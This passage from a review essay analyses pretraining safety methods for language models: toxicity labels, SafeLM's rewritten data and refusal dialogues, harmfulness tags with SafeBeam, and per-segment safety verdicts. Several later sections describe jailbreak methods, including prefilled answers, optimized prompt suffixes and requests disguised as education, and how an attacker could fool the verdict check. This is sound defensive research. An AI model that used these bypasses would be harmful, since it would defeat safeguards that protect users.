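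The 61% figure also lacks a proper control, because the team reports no test in which an ordinary or filtered model received the same instruction. Some of INST's improvement could come from the prompt's wording alone, since a polite opening may lower toxicity even in a model that never trained on labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* found that putting Wikipedia's web address before the text lowered toxicity in an ordinary model, though less than in one trained with web addresses.

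The filter was also mild, replacing only 4.1% of the samples, so the 17% figure understates what filtering can do. In the smallest setting, the team tried stricter cut-offs. The probability of toxic output fell by 31% at a cut-off of 0.4 and by 37% at 0.35, with average accuracy on standard tests almost unchanged. They went no further because they expected clean replacement text to be hard to find in sufficient quantity. That is doubtful for the smaller runs, which needed 192 billion tokens. By the team's own figures, almost three-quarters of the corpus, about 250 billion tokens, scored below 0.2. INST with its instruction still beat every filter they tried.

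As in the study by Korbak and colleagues, the same classifier labelled the text and scored the output. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend this by citing earlier work in which Perspective's scores correlated at 0.97 with human ratings. They also compare their results with published figures for two methods applied after pretraining. The first fine-tunes a model on clean text written by a language model. It cut toxic output by 38%, compared with 60% for INST with its instruction. The second uses two extra models to adjust word probabilities as the main model generates text. It cut toxic output slightly more than INST did (70% against 64%) but lost 15% of its accuracy on standard tests, while INST lost 1.3%. These comparisons are rough because the baselines differed between studies.

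### How many labels a model needs

Prabhumoye and colleagues conclude that instructions (INST) work better than scores (MEDA), but their own experiments suggest that much of the difference came from how many samples were labelled. INST labelled nine-tenths of the clean samples and MEDA only half. When they raised MEDA's share to nine-tenths in the smallest setting, its toxicity reduction with the label rose from 50% to 60%, about the same as INST's 59%. When both labelled half, INST was ahead by 55% to 50%, but when both labelled 11%, MEDA was ahead by 44% to 37%. They kept MEDA at one half because that share gave its best average across all the tests.

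The larger models needed fewer labels. With q at 0.11, only 3.8% of the corpus had a non-toxic instruction and about 7.5% had any label. Giving the instruction to the 1.3-billion-parameter models still cut toxic output by 60% in one setting and 51% in the other, compared with 63% and 64% when they were trained with the full set of labels. For the 357-million-parameter models, the reductions were only 37% and 27%. This is the study's best evidence for partial labelling. If the trend continues at larger sizes, a large model could learn to respond to a label when only a small share of its data is labelled.

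Finer labels did not help. When the team wrote Perspective's exact score, to two decimal places, in front of each sample, the probability of toxic output fell by only 7%. They don't explain why, but perhaps each score appeared too rarely for the model to learn what it meant. Marking degrees of toxicity, as Korbak and colleagues had suggested, takes more than replacing two labels with many numbers.

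### Effects on ability and on recognizing abuse

Average accuracy on five standard tests of word prediction, inference and common sense barely changed. INST scored slightly higher than the ordinary model in three of the four main settings and slightly lower in the fourth (53.7% against 54.4%). The team ran these tests without a label, but the 61% reduction in toxicity applies only with one. They tested the model's ability with a label on only one task, turning structured data into short descriptions, and found no consistent loss.

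They also tested whether the models could recognize abuse, an ability they had expected filtering to weaken. Each model read 32 worked examples and then judged whether posts were offensive, lewd or deliberately insulting, and whether they targeted a group or an individual. They scored the models by AUC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random offending post above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50.

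The 357-million-parameter models scored close to chance, with averages between 49.5 and 52.2. The 1.3-billion-parameter models scored between 53.0 and 57.2, and no method was consistently best. Averaged over the four settings, filtering improved on the ordinary model by 2.5%, MEDA by 1.4% and INST by 1.3%, but gains this small on scores this close to chance mean little. The results for the 8.3-billion-parameter models are more informative. The ordinary model scored 54.7, the filtered model 61.0 and the INST model 61.7.

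These results don't support the worry that filtering leaves a model unable to recognize abuse, at least when the filter keeps everything with a toxicity score up to 0.5. The only sign of harm came from a separate pair of 357-million-parameter models. For one of them, the team deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them, and its AUC was 8% lower than an unfiltered model's. This is weak evidence, because models of that size performed close to chance anyway.

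### PaLM 2

Google used toxicity labels in a commercial model, PaLM 2, at about the same time. According to the outline in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Google used signals from Perspective API to mark the toxicity of text in part of the pretraining data with control tokens. Whoever runs the model can then supply a token to control how toxic its output is, which Google advertised as "built-in control over toxic generation". By the same account, the labels did not hurt performance in general.

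*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review of open problems in the field, reports that labelling only a fraction of the documents was enough to reduce PaLM 2's toxicity drastically. The review contrasts this with the finding of Korbak and colleagues that feedback throughout pretraining is critical, but the two findings are compatible. Korbak and colleagues compared labels used from the start with labels added late, while the PaLM 2 result concerns the share of documents with a label. A developer can label a small share of the documents throughout pretraining. The PaLM 2 result also fits NVIDIA's finding that its larger models needed fewer labels.

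Google disclosed too little about PaLM 2's control tokens for anyone to reproduce the method, according to *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open collection of pretraining text and reviews what other developers have disclosed about their data. The paper notes that Google also did not publish the unit of text that Perspective scored or the threshold for calling it toxic. It is therefore unclear whether a PaLM 2 token covered one sentence, as in the work of Korbak and colleagues, or a long passage, as at NVIDIA. It is also unclear how much of the improvement would remain without the token, which is where NVIDIA's method was weakest. Google said only that the corpus was larger than the one for the previous PaLM model, without giving its size.

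### Production models after PaLM 2

The clearest sign of the method in a later production model is in Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which lists "conditional pre-training" among the ways Google builds safety into its models, alongside data filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The report explains the other three but not conditional pre-training. It doesn't mention tokens or toxicity labels in connection with it, or give the share of data involved. Google may have reused the PaLM 2 method, but the phrase could also refer to labels for something else.

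Other reports describe more conventional measures. In its report on the first *Gemini* (2023) models, which succeeded PaLM 2, Google said that it filtered the training data for high-risk content and reduced safety risks in the model mostly through post-training. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* also describe filtering and post-training. The safety sections of these reports do not describe toxicity control tokens.

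Surveys also suggest that labelling is rare. Wang and colleagues tabulate the pretraining safety measures behind 17 models and datasets, and PaLM 2 is the only one they mark as using annotations of toxic text. Their discussion of such annotations also cites the reports on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but their table doesn't list the method for either model. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the measures against harmful text into eight types, all of which select or remove text. However, a survey of filtering might not pick up labelling.

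Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that developers disclose less about their data than they did a few years ago. Many recent reports describe filtering in a sentence or two, and ten of the surveyed models came with no description of it. A developer could therefore be using control tokens today without anyone outside the company knowing.

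## The case for rewriting: safe retellings, refusal dialogues and moral lessons

A model trained with labels can still write the harmful text it was trained on, and in NVIDIA's experiments most of the safety disappeared when the prompt left out the label. Rewriting avoids this dependence on labels because the developer replaces harmful passages before training. An attacker has no "bad" token to type, and the model needs no special prompt to behave well. But the developer has to trust another language model to preserve the useful information in the original passages.

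Maini and colleagues made the fullest case for rewriting in the project that produced SafeLM, a small open model. Attackers keep finding prompts that make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests, and researchers have found it very hard, perhaps impossible, to remove specific knowledge from finished models. Maini and colleagues conclude that post-training redirects or suppresses harmful abilities but leaves them in place, which they summarise as "alignment is not unlearning". They compare a model to an onion, in which post-training can remove bad behaviour near the surface but doesn't reach what the model learned early in pretraining, at the core.

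They reject deleting harmful text before pretraining, though it looks like the obvious remedy if that is right. They argue that harmful pages also contain facts a model should know, such as the history of the Holocaust, which they want it to learn about as a tragedy. They also expect a model that has never encountered harmful subjects to handle them badly when a user raises one. Children, they point out, learn about violence and injustice at home and in classrooms, where an adult explains, and they likewise tell the rewriting model that avoidance "is not a solution to safe upbringing".

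The comparison with childhood is loose, because children meet the hardest subjects after years of protected learning, whereas SafeLM's training mixed in the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons from the start. Sam and colleagues, many of whom also worked on SafeLM, later tested a staged version of this training.

### Scoring the web from 0 to 5

The first step is to score every document. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages and give a reason for each score. Mild swearing scores 1, and a minor insult or a brief mention of political or religious beliefs scores 2. Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content and moderate violence score 3, slurs and conspiracy theories 4, and violent threats or instructions for crimes 5. Each page gets the highest score that applies. In their worked example, a remark that people should overthrow a corrupt government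 scores 4. The rubric measures how suitable a text is for a general audience, including children, more than how dangerous it is.

Two cheaper classifiers then scored the corpus. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open chat model, which worked from the same written rubric. The other was a small embedding model (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers), fine-tuned to predict the GPT-4o-mini scores. The final score was the higher of the two:

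s(x) = max(s₁(x), s₂(x))

This rule misses a harmful page only if both classifiers miss it, but it flags a harmless page if either classifier wrongly flags it. If each classifier misses 20% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harmful pages and wrongly flag 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the harmless ones. Maini and colleagues accepted more false alarms because they wanted the part of the corpus marked safe to be as clean as possible.

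False alarms can be very common. Maini and colleagues released a larger version of the embedding classifier, which Minder and colleagues ran on a different corpus. The classifier gave 77.4% of documents a 0, 20.6% a score from 1 to 3, and 2.0% a 4 or 5. Minder and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, rescore 975 of the documents that had scored 5. Opus confirmed that score for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% harmless. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, domain registration records and source code. SafeLM used a different corpus and took its scores from two classifiers, so its error rates may differ. Still, the audit suggests that many of SafeLM's refusal dialogues came from harmless pages.

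### From harmful page to lesson, refusal and essay

Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model from Meta, recontextualized the pages that scored from 1 to 3. For each page, a program picked a format at random from a list that included a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a podcast, an inspirational talk, a children's video, and a conversation between a parent and child or between two friends. Nearly all the formats address children aged about 11 to 14. The model's instructions were to keep all the core ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence harmless when read on its own. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has more than 100 billion tokens.

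The team needed several attempts to find prompts that worked. When they asked for a summary that put sensitive themes in context, the output was so cautious that it often skipped important details. Asking for a disclaimer at the start made the text wordy, and details were still missing. Asking for a script for a teacher to read aloud preserved more of the facts. The team also searched the rewritten text for a list of harmful phrases and found far fewer than in the original. Some should remain, because the text has to name the harmful things it explains.

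In one published example, the original text is an image archive's page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the three Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is mostly prompts to log in and comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that these killings were called lynchings, that they often had to do with racism, and that everyone deserves kindness.

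The rewriting adds the moral context that the caption lacks and drops the clutter. But the published part of the conversation leaves out the city, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade, which may be the most revealing fact on the page. It also adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention. A single example can't show how often rewriting loses or invents details, but Maini and colleagues chose this one to demonstrate the technique.

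The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into a native refusal dataset called RefuseWeb. A language model wrote a dialogue for each page, basing the user's request on the page's harmful content. The assistant has to refuse clearly without judging the person, explain the problem briefly and suggest an alternative where there is one. The team then replaced the words "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. SafeLM was therefore trained on refusals from many kinds of speaker, which may make refusing less dependent on one chat format.

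Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the dialogues as short articles like those on educational websites and ethics blogs. The articles are in the third person and focus on the principle behind the refusal, without the original exchange. They form the third dataset, Moral Education.

Neither of these datasets retells the original page. A dialogue contains only what the user's request mentions of the page, and each essay is rewritten from a dialogue. The argument that rewriting preserves knowledge therefore applies only to pages with scores from 1 to 3. SafeLM's recipe deletes the worst pages and replaces them with examples of how to respond when their subjects come up. That seems sensible for instructions on committing crimes, but it makes the recipe partly a filtering method.

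### Results before and after post-training

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters using the recipe for SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face. The corpus combined web pages with mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection selected for educational value, so even the "raw" data were cleaner than the web as a whole.

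They measured safety at three points, the first immediately after pretraining. A model cannot yet answer requests at that stage, so they turned harmful requests into unfinished passages for it to complete. The ordinary model's attack success rate was 44%, and the safety-pretrained model's was 11%.

The second measurement came after all the models had gone through post-training on general dialogues and safety data, including refusals. Maini and colleagues tested them with direct requests from four standard collections of harmful prompts, and they describe the success rates as near zero for every model. (They also report that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled in the next step, so it must have started at around 10%.) For the third measurement, they fine-tuned each model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and repeated the test. They used this final figure to compare the datasets,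 adding one at a time:

| Pretraining text | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

The 43.8% in this table is unrelated to the 44% for the ordinary model before post-training, because the two figures come from different models, stages and tests. Adding harmfulness tags and generating text with a method that uses them lowered the figure in the last row further, to about 8%.

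Moral lessons brought the smallest of the three reductions in both absolute and relative terms, although Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain. The model with moral lessons did have the lowest rate, but adding them cut the rate by 20%, compared with 23% for rewriting and 25% for refusals. Rewriting lowered the rate by 5.2 points compared with raw data, but it looks most impressive when compared with the model trained only on the safest pages.

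### The model trained only on the safest pages

The most surprising result in the table is that the model trained on the cleanest text complied with harmful requests most often, 43.8% of the time. Maini and colleagues explain that it never saw unsafe patterns and so did not learn how to respond to them.

This explanation fits poorly with the first half of their argument. If the main problem were harmful material in the model's core, the model that had absorbed the least of it should have been the hardest to corrupt. The results fit better with the claim that a model needs practice in responding to harmful subjects, and that pretraining is a good time for it.

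Li, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Safe Data* that a model trained without harmful text can still be unsafe, because it may combine knowledge and skills that are harmless separately. For example, a model that has read ordinary chemistry and learned to follow instructions may be able to give a dangerous answer that it never read. This is an objection to rewriting as well as to deletion, because both try to make the model safe by making its training text safe. RefuseWeb partly addresses this by teaching the model how to respond to harmful requests, whatever it knows.

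The result for the safest pages also comes from an unusually strict filter. It removed every page that scored above 0, and under the rubric a page that briefly mentions religion should get a 2. The same rule would delete 22.6% of the documents in the corpus that Minder and colleagues scored. Their own filter removed only documents that scored 3 or above, which were about 5% of the corpus. The 43.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a developer deletes only dangerous instructions.

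Sam and colleagues got a partly similar result with the same datasets and a model of the same size. Under ordinary text generation, their model trained only on safe text was the least safe of four immediately after pretraining. The other three had all received the rewritten text and refusals at some stage. The study therefore supports adding those datasets to safe text, but it doesn't repeat the comparison between safe and raw text, because none of its models trained on raw data. In the earlier comparison, the two models differed by five points. If that test used 500 prompts and the two results are treated as independent, the choice of prompts alone would give the difference a standard error of about three points. Repeating the pretraining would add more variation.

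### Whether rewriting saves knowledge

Tests by Maini and colleagues don't show what they argue, that deletion loses facts and rewriting keeps them. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, the model trained on raw data answered 35.2% of questions correctly, and the model trained on the safest pages answered 34.6%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the score to 33.0%. Averaged over nine standard tests, the raw-data model scored 42.8% and the safest-pages model 42.7%.

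Sam and colleagues found the opposite on the same quiz. Their model trained with the safety datasets from the start of pretraining scored 12.7%, while the one trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. This supports the claim that deletion loses knowledge. However, all their scores on this quiz were much lower than in the earlier study, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from that of the other additions.

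A general quiz is also a poor test of the argument. Rewriting should help most with subjects that a filter tends to remove, such as genocide, lynching and drug abuse, and the capability tests in these studies don't target them. A better test would take factual questions from the flagged pages and compare models trained on the originals, the rewritten versions and neither. It would also catch errors like the one about the trees in the Duluth example.

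### Other explanations for the improvement

Because Maini and colleagues added the three datasets one after another, the measured effect of each may depend on the order. The table covers four of the eight possible combinations, counting the one with no datasets, and includes no model with refusals but without rewriting. The order particularly disadvantages the moral lessons, which came last and were made from the refusal dialogues, so the model may already have learned much of what they teach. They might have produced the largest reduction if they had been added first.

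Another useful comparison would be a model trained on the raw data, harmful pages included, with refusals and moral lessons added. If that model did as well as the one at 20.0%, a developer could skip the deletion and the 100 billion tokens of retelling. The refusals and lessons come from the pages with the highest scores, which were only 2.0% of documents in the corpus that Minder and colleagues scored. Pages eligible for retelling were about ten times as common.

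Each step of the ablation also changed the amount or kind of text, because an added dataset either lengthens the training or replaces other text. All of SafeWeb was written by a Llama chat model that Meta had already trained to be polite and cautious. SafeLM may have become safer partly by imitating that style for 100 billion tokens, whatever the subject. The ablation doesn't include the model needed to check this, which would be trained on the same amount of harmless text, rewritten by Llama in the same classroom formats.

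The refusal dialogues also resemble the tests, because in both someone asks for help with something harmful and the right response is to decline. The prompt used to create the dialogues lists eight kinds of harm, including malware, fraud and disinformation, and all eight are categories in JailbreakBench, one of the four test collections. It isn't surprising, then, that training on the dialogues helped. The improvement from SafeWeb is better evidence that the way pretraining text frames a subject affects later behaviour, because the prompts used to create it were for lessons rather than refusals.

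The judge may also be a source of error. Maini and colleagues had a language model decide whether each answer was harmful, using a slightly altered version of the HarmBench instructions. These reasonably tell the judge to ignore vague answers and answers that only discuss the harmful behaviour. But SafeLM trained on a lot of text that surrounds sensitive material with warnings and explanation. If it gave usable instructions in the form of a lesson, the judge might mistake them for discussion. That error would favour SafeLM over the ordinary model, so using the same judge for both doesn't remove the problem. Human ratings of a sample of answers from each model would show how much it matters.

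It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. GSM8K hardly affected most of the chat models that Cao and colleagues tested. A small model with fairly light post-training may be easier to disrupt, which would exaggerate the advantage of safety pretraining. SafeLM also learned from text written by a model several times its size, whereas a much larger model would be learning sensitive history and science from text that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote for children. The developer could use a stronger model to write the text, at greater cost.

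### Harmful requests presented as education

Rewriting may also create a new weakness. In an early post about their method, Minder and colleagues compared their models with SafeLM and found that SafeLM did worse mainly on PAP, a benchmark of harmful requests rephrased to be persuasive. For example, a request for a fraudulent e-mail might become a request for a sample to use in staff training. Minder and colleagues describe these prompts as harmful requests framed as educational content. They hypothesize that SafeLM is vulnerable to them because its training turned harmful material into educational material.

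All the published formats for SafeWeb are educational in some way. A model trained on them may learn that when a sensitive subject comes up in a lesson, the text goes on to explain it. A user could then plausibly get an explanation by framing a request as a lesson, even if the model would refuse the same request made bluntly. However, SafeWeb's lessons are full of warnings, and its prompts forbid sentences that encourage harm. To answer a dangerous request, the model would have to combine the lesson format with details from elsewhere in its training.

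The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. SafeLM was trained on a different corpus with about ten times as many tokens, and its post-training was also different. When Minder and colleagues gave their model post-training data comparable to SafeLM's, it was slightly less safe overall than SafeLM. PAP also covers more than education, since many of its prompts appeal to logic or to the authority of experts.

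Two of their other models also did badly on PAP, although neither had trained on educational rewriting. A reader of the post pointed out that PAP attacks had a 0% success rate against their ordinary model. The rate was about 6% for both their filtered model and one that received reflections only in midtraining (the last part of pretraining). The full paper uses 50 PAP prompts. If the post used the same set, 6% is three successful attacks, which could easily be chance. Minder and colleagues agreed that such tests were close to saturated, meaning that most models score too near zero for the differences to be informative.

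The full paper adds a broader comparison on eight sets of attacks. Overall, the attacks succeeded less often against SafeLM than against any version of the paper's own 1.7-billion-parameter model, though SafeLM also refused about a third of harmless requests. Attacks on SafeLM succeeded more often when its post-training was replaced with the paper's own, so some of its resistance depended on that stage.

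In the post, Minder and colleagues said they were working on a model trained on their own corpus with SafeLM's style of rewriting, which would have allowed a data-matched comparison. The full paper uses the released SafeLM model instead. A direct test of the hypothesis would train one model on harmful pages rewritten as lessons and another on the same pages rewritten in a different form, such as news reports or court judgments. If the model trained on lessons complied more often with requests framed as education, but not with other requests, the classroom format would be the likely cause.

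## Training the model to predict the warning: harmfulness tags and safety verdicts

In a part of SafeLM's recipe that involves no rewriting, Maini and colleagues insert a special warning token, which reads "potentially unsafe content", into harmful passages. The "bad" token of Korbak and colleagues is similar, but it comes before the text, where whoever runs the model can set it. A harmfulness tag comes in the middle of the text or after it, so the model has to predict it from the words so far, and the tag works as a detector.

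Let x be a passage and c its label. The chain rule allows two ways of writing the probability of the pair:

p(c, x) = p(c) · p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x)

Conditional training puts the label c before the text x, so the model learns p(x | c). When the label comes after the text, the model learns p(c | x), the probability that a given text is harmful. It also learns p(x), as in ordinary pretraining, so the label alone doesn't stop the model from writing harmful text. Some other part of the system has to read the label and act on it.

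Predicting labels may also help a model learn in general. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tested labels such as topic, quality and web address, and placed some of them after the document. When the helpful ones came after the document, a model matched standard pretraining with 20% fewer tokens, though labels in front saved more on average. But a model that had to predict fine-grained quality scores learned less about the topics of documents than one that predicted coarse scores, perhaps because it focused too much on the scores. None of these labels concerned safety, but the result is a reason to keep a warning simple.

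Maini and colleagues extended an idea that other researchers had tried in fine-tuning. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three finished chat models to predict a "red flag" token while writing something harmful. Their objective adds up three terms:

L = −a Σ log p(flag | request, answer so far) + b · KL(text after the flag) + c · KL(harmless conversations)

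The sum runs over positions in a harmful answer, up to a randomly chosen point, and rewards the model for assigning high probability to the flag at each one. The two KL terms penalize differences from the original model's predictions after a flag and in harmless conversations. The coefficients a, b and c weight the terms. Training therefore adds the flag but otherwise leaves the model's writing unchanged, including its harmful answers. Refusal training makes a much larger change because it has to replace the whole answer.

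The company running the model can read the flag's probability at every step and intervene when it exceeds a threshold, without waiting for the flag to appear. Xhonneux and colleagues set the threshold at 0.001 for two of their models and 0.01 for the third. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but raises more false alarms. A separate classifier could do the same job, but Xhonneux and colleagues argue that a detector inside the model improves as the model does. They also argue that the two tend to fail on different answers, so the company gains by using both.

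### SafeLM's tag

SafeLM learns its tag during pretraining. A program inserts the tag at random positions in passages that the safety scores mark as harmful, so that tags make up 5% of each passage, or about 50 tags per 1,000 tokens. Safe text gets no tags. Sam and colleagues explain that the tag is treated as ordinary text in training, and the model learns to predict it with the usual next-token objective.

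Random placement limits how high the tag's probability can go. Let q be the probability that a passage is harmful, given the words so far. A model that learned perfectly would predict

p(tag next | words so far) = 0.05 · q

Even when a passage is certain to be harmful, the tag gets a probability of only 5%. A probability of 4%, though low, therefore means the passage is 80% likely to be harmful. The tag can also appear before the harmful words, so the model has to learn how harmful passages begin.

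Maini and colleagues also tried tagging 3% and 10% of positions, and found that 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. If a model matched the formula exactly, the rate should matter little to a method that only ranks texts by tag probability, because changing it multiplies every probability by the same number. But real models learn imperfectly, and a lower rate gives them fewer examples of the tag, while a higher one interrupts the text more often.

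In post-training, they tagged a small share of the example answers too, so that the model would keep using the tag in conversation.

Maini and colleagues check the tag's probability at every step, rather than simply stopping SafeLM when it writes a tag. Waiting for a tag would often mean stopping too late. If the tag has a 5% chance of appearing at each position, a harmful answer has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of reaching 20 tokens without one, and a 5% chance of reaching 60.

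### SafeBeam, step by step

Chat models usually write by picking each token at random according to its predicted probability. Beam search keeps several unfinished versions of the answer, called beams, and extends them side by side. Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam, adds a safety check. With k beams, each step goes as follows:

1. For each beam, take the N most probable next tokens and make a longer version of the answer with each one.
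2. Calculate the total probability of each version by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Feed each version back into the model and read off the probability that the tag comes next.
4. Discard the half of the versions with the highest tag probabilities.
5. Of the remaining versions, keep the k with the highest total probability.

When the answers are long enough, SafeBeam returns the most probable one.

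Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car. To keep the example small, let k be 1 and N be 4, with invented probabilities:

| Answer so far | Total probability | Probability of the tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.40 | 0.030 | Discarded |
| "You" | 0.25 | 0.012 | Discarded |
| "Ask" | 0.20 | 0.004 | Kept |
| "Sorry" | 0.15 | 0.001 | Passes the check but is less probable than "Ask" |

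Ordinary beam search would choose "First" and probably go on to a list of steps. SafeBeam discards "First" and "You", then chooses "Ask" over "Sorry" because 0.20 is greater than 0.15. The answer might go on to suggest that the user ask the neighbour for the key. SafeBeam can therefore steer a model to a harmless answer without making it refuse.

The check's obvious weakness is that it always discards half the versions, whatever their tag probabilities. If the four probabilities were 0.045, 0.046, 0.047 and 0.049, every version would be at least 90% likely to be harmful, but SafeBeam would still keep two. If the user wanted a soup recipe and all four probabilities were below 0.0001, it would still discard two, perhaps the best ones, over meaningless differences. A fixed threshold like the one Xhonneux and colleagues used avoids both problems, though somebody has to choose it.

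Sam and colleagues add a rule that generation stops if the model itself produces the tag in an answer, and they suggest that the provider then show the user a standard refusal. They found that SafeBeam refused slightly more harmless requests when the safety data came earlier in pretraining.

SafeBeam also needs much more computation than ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues ran it with 10 beams and up to 256 tokens per answer. If each beam has 10 candidate tokens, the model must process 100 versions for every token of the answer, while ordinary sampling processes one. Hardware can process many versions at once, so answers wouldn't take a hundred times as long, but the same machines would serve far fewer users. The provider also couldn't safely show the user any words until SafeBeam had chosen a beam, whereas most chat services display an answer as the model writes it.

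After benign fine-tuning, attacks on SafeLM succeeded 20% of the time when it was trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons alone, and about 8% of the time when the tag and SafeBeam were added. Adding the tag only at the fine-tuning stage gave about 30%. The drop from 20% to 8% combines the effects of the tag and beam search. Beam search tends to select a model's most probable answer, which after safety training is often a refusal, so it might also have improved the results of the model without tags. Testing the untagged model with beam search would separate the two effects.

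Tagging also requires keeping some of the wording that rewriting was supposed to remove in the training text, because a model can learn what the tag means only from harmful passages.

### A verdict after every segment

Li and colleagues' method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, adds a safety verdict at regular intervals, after safe text as well as unsafe text. A program splits each document into segments of up to about 100 words, breaking between sentences. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small open safety classifier, judges each segment, and the program inserts the verdict directly after the segment. A verdict is a word or two, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe: Violent". An end-of-text token follows every unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop once it has judged its own writing to be unsafe.

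If s₁, s₂, … are the segments of a document and v₁, v₂, … their verdicts, the model maximizes

L = Σ log p(sᵢ | earlier segments and verdicts) + Σ log p(vᵢ | everything up to the end of sᵢ)

The sum over verdicts trains the detector. Because every segment gets a verdict, the probability of "Unsafe" can rise to 1, whereas the probability of SafeLM's tag stays at or below about 0.05. The model also needs no special search, because it generates verdicts as it writes and stops itself after an "Unsafe" one. If a segment is 130 tokens long and a verdict takes six, the verdicts make an answer less than 5% longer, which adds far less computation than SafeBeam does.

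Post-training has to use the same format. Each example answer begins with a verdict on the user's request, includes more verdicts at regular intervals and ends with a final one. When Li and colleagues put verdicts into pretraining but not post-training, the model still gave harmful answers to 58% of requests in a test where the attacker supplied the first few words of the answer, compared with 65% for an ordinary model.

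For their main experiments, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, which also supplied SafeLM's web pages. The baseline model was trained on the same pretraining text and post-training data, including standard safety examples, but without verdicts. They also tested SafeLM itself, which is the same size but was trained on about six times as many tokens. The results below are from the paper's first version, from June 2026. A November revision changed several figures but not the main conclusions.

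### How well the model judges text

Li and colleagues had Qwen2-72B, a large model without safety training, answer requests from four safety test sets, so that harmful requests would get harmful answers. Their own model recognized 88% of the unsafe answers (91% in the November revision) and correctly judged 94% of the safe ones to be safe. A model that had learned the verdicts only in post-training recognized fewer of the unsafe answers in both versions of the paper. Their model nearly matched Qwen3Guard, the smaller model that supplied the training verdicts, which scored 91% and 96% on the same answers.

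It was worse at judging requests. It caught 95% of unsafe requests but also flagged 44% of safe ones. Its teacher, Qwen3Guard, flagged 37% of the same safe requests, so the model probably learned much of this over-flagging from it. XSTest, one of the four test sets, deliberately includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the model flagged 17% of those.

The model gives its verdict at the start of the answer and has learned to stop after an unsafe verdict, so a false alarm can leave a harmless request unanswered. False alarms rarely caused problems on 300 everyday requests, where a judge model rated 96% of the answers helpful, compared with 94% for the baseline and 89% for SafeLM. The model's average score on six general tests was slightly lower than the baseline's (46.8 against 47.6).

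### Attacks on the start of an answer

All three models refused nearly all direct harmful requests, so Li and colleagues turned to stronger attacks. In a prefilled answer, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant reply and the model continues from there. In an optimized prompt, a program searches for wording that makes the model comply. One such program adds a string of characters to the end of the request, and another writes readable prompts. The table shows how often each attack led to a harmful answer, according to a judge model:

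| Attack | Baseline | SafeLM | Model with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 65.2% | 60.9% | 6.4% |
| Optimized ending, first set of requests | 19.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% |
| Optimized ending, second set of requests | 44.0% | 23.6% | 0.2% |
| Optimized readable prompt | 4.8% | 6.3% | 1.3% |

Prefilled answers work because refusal training mostly affects the first few words, and a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. Verdicts give the model another chance to stop at the end of every segment. In one published example, a prefilled opening leads the model to write one sentence of advice on claiming for children who don't exist. It then gives the verdict "Unsafe", names the category and stops.

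A user could still read everything before the verdict, which may be 100 words of instructions, unless the provider withholds each segment until its verdict arrives. More frequent verdicts seem to help. Li and colleagues trained smaller models, with 360 million parameters, on verdicts every 100, 200, 300 or 1,000 words, and prefilled answers succeeded 21%, 27%, 39% and 33% of the time, respectively. Optimized endings also succeeded least often with verdicts every 100 words, but showed no steady trend at longer intervals.

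These were general-purpose attacks, and an attacker who knew about the verdicts could do better. They could use a program to search for wording that produces both a false "Safe" and a compliant answer. An attacker who can prefill the answer could also type "Safe" themselves, which Li and colleagues tried only in a synthetic medical environment they had built for other experiments. The results in the table are strong evidence that the defence works against known attacks, but weaker evidence that it would work against someone who has studied it.

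The comparison with SafeLM may also be unfair, because most of the benefit of SafeLM's tag comes from SafeBeam, and Li and colleagues may have tested SafeLM with ordinary sampling. Even so, the very wide gap on prefilled answers suggests that SafeLM's rewritten text and refusals do little for a model once it has started to comply.

The verdicts may not need to be inside the model at all. Qwen3Guard is about a third of the size of the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on its verdicts, and it judges answers slightly better. A provider could leave the main model unchanged and run Qwen3Guard on each segment of its output. That should stop many of the same attacks, and the provider could replace the classifier later without pretraining again. Built-in verdicts avoid the need to run another model, and they may become more accurate than the classifier in a much larger model that can interpret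 its own output better.

### What customers can undo

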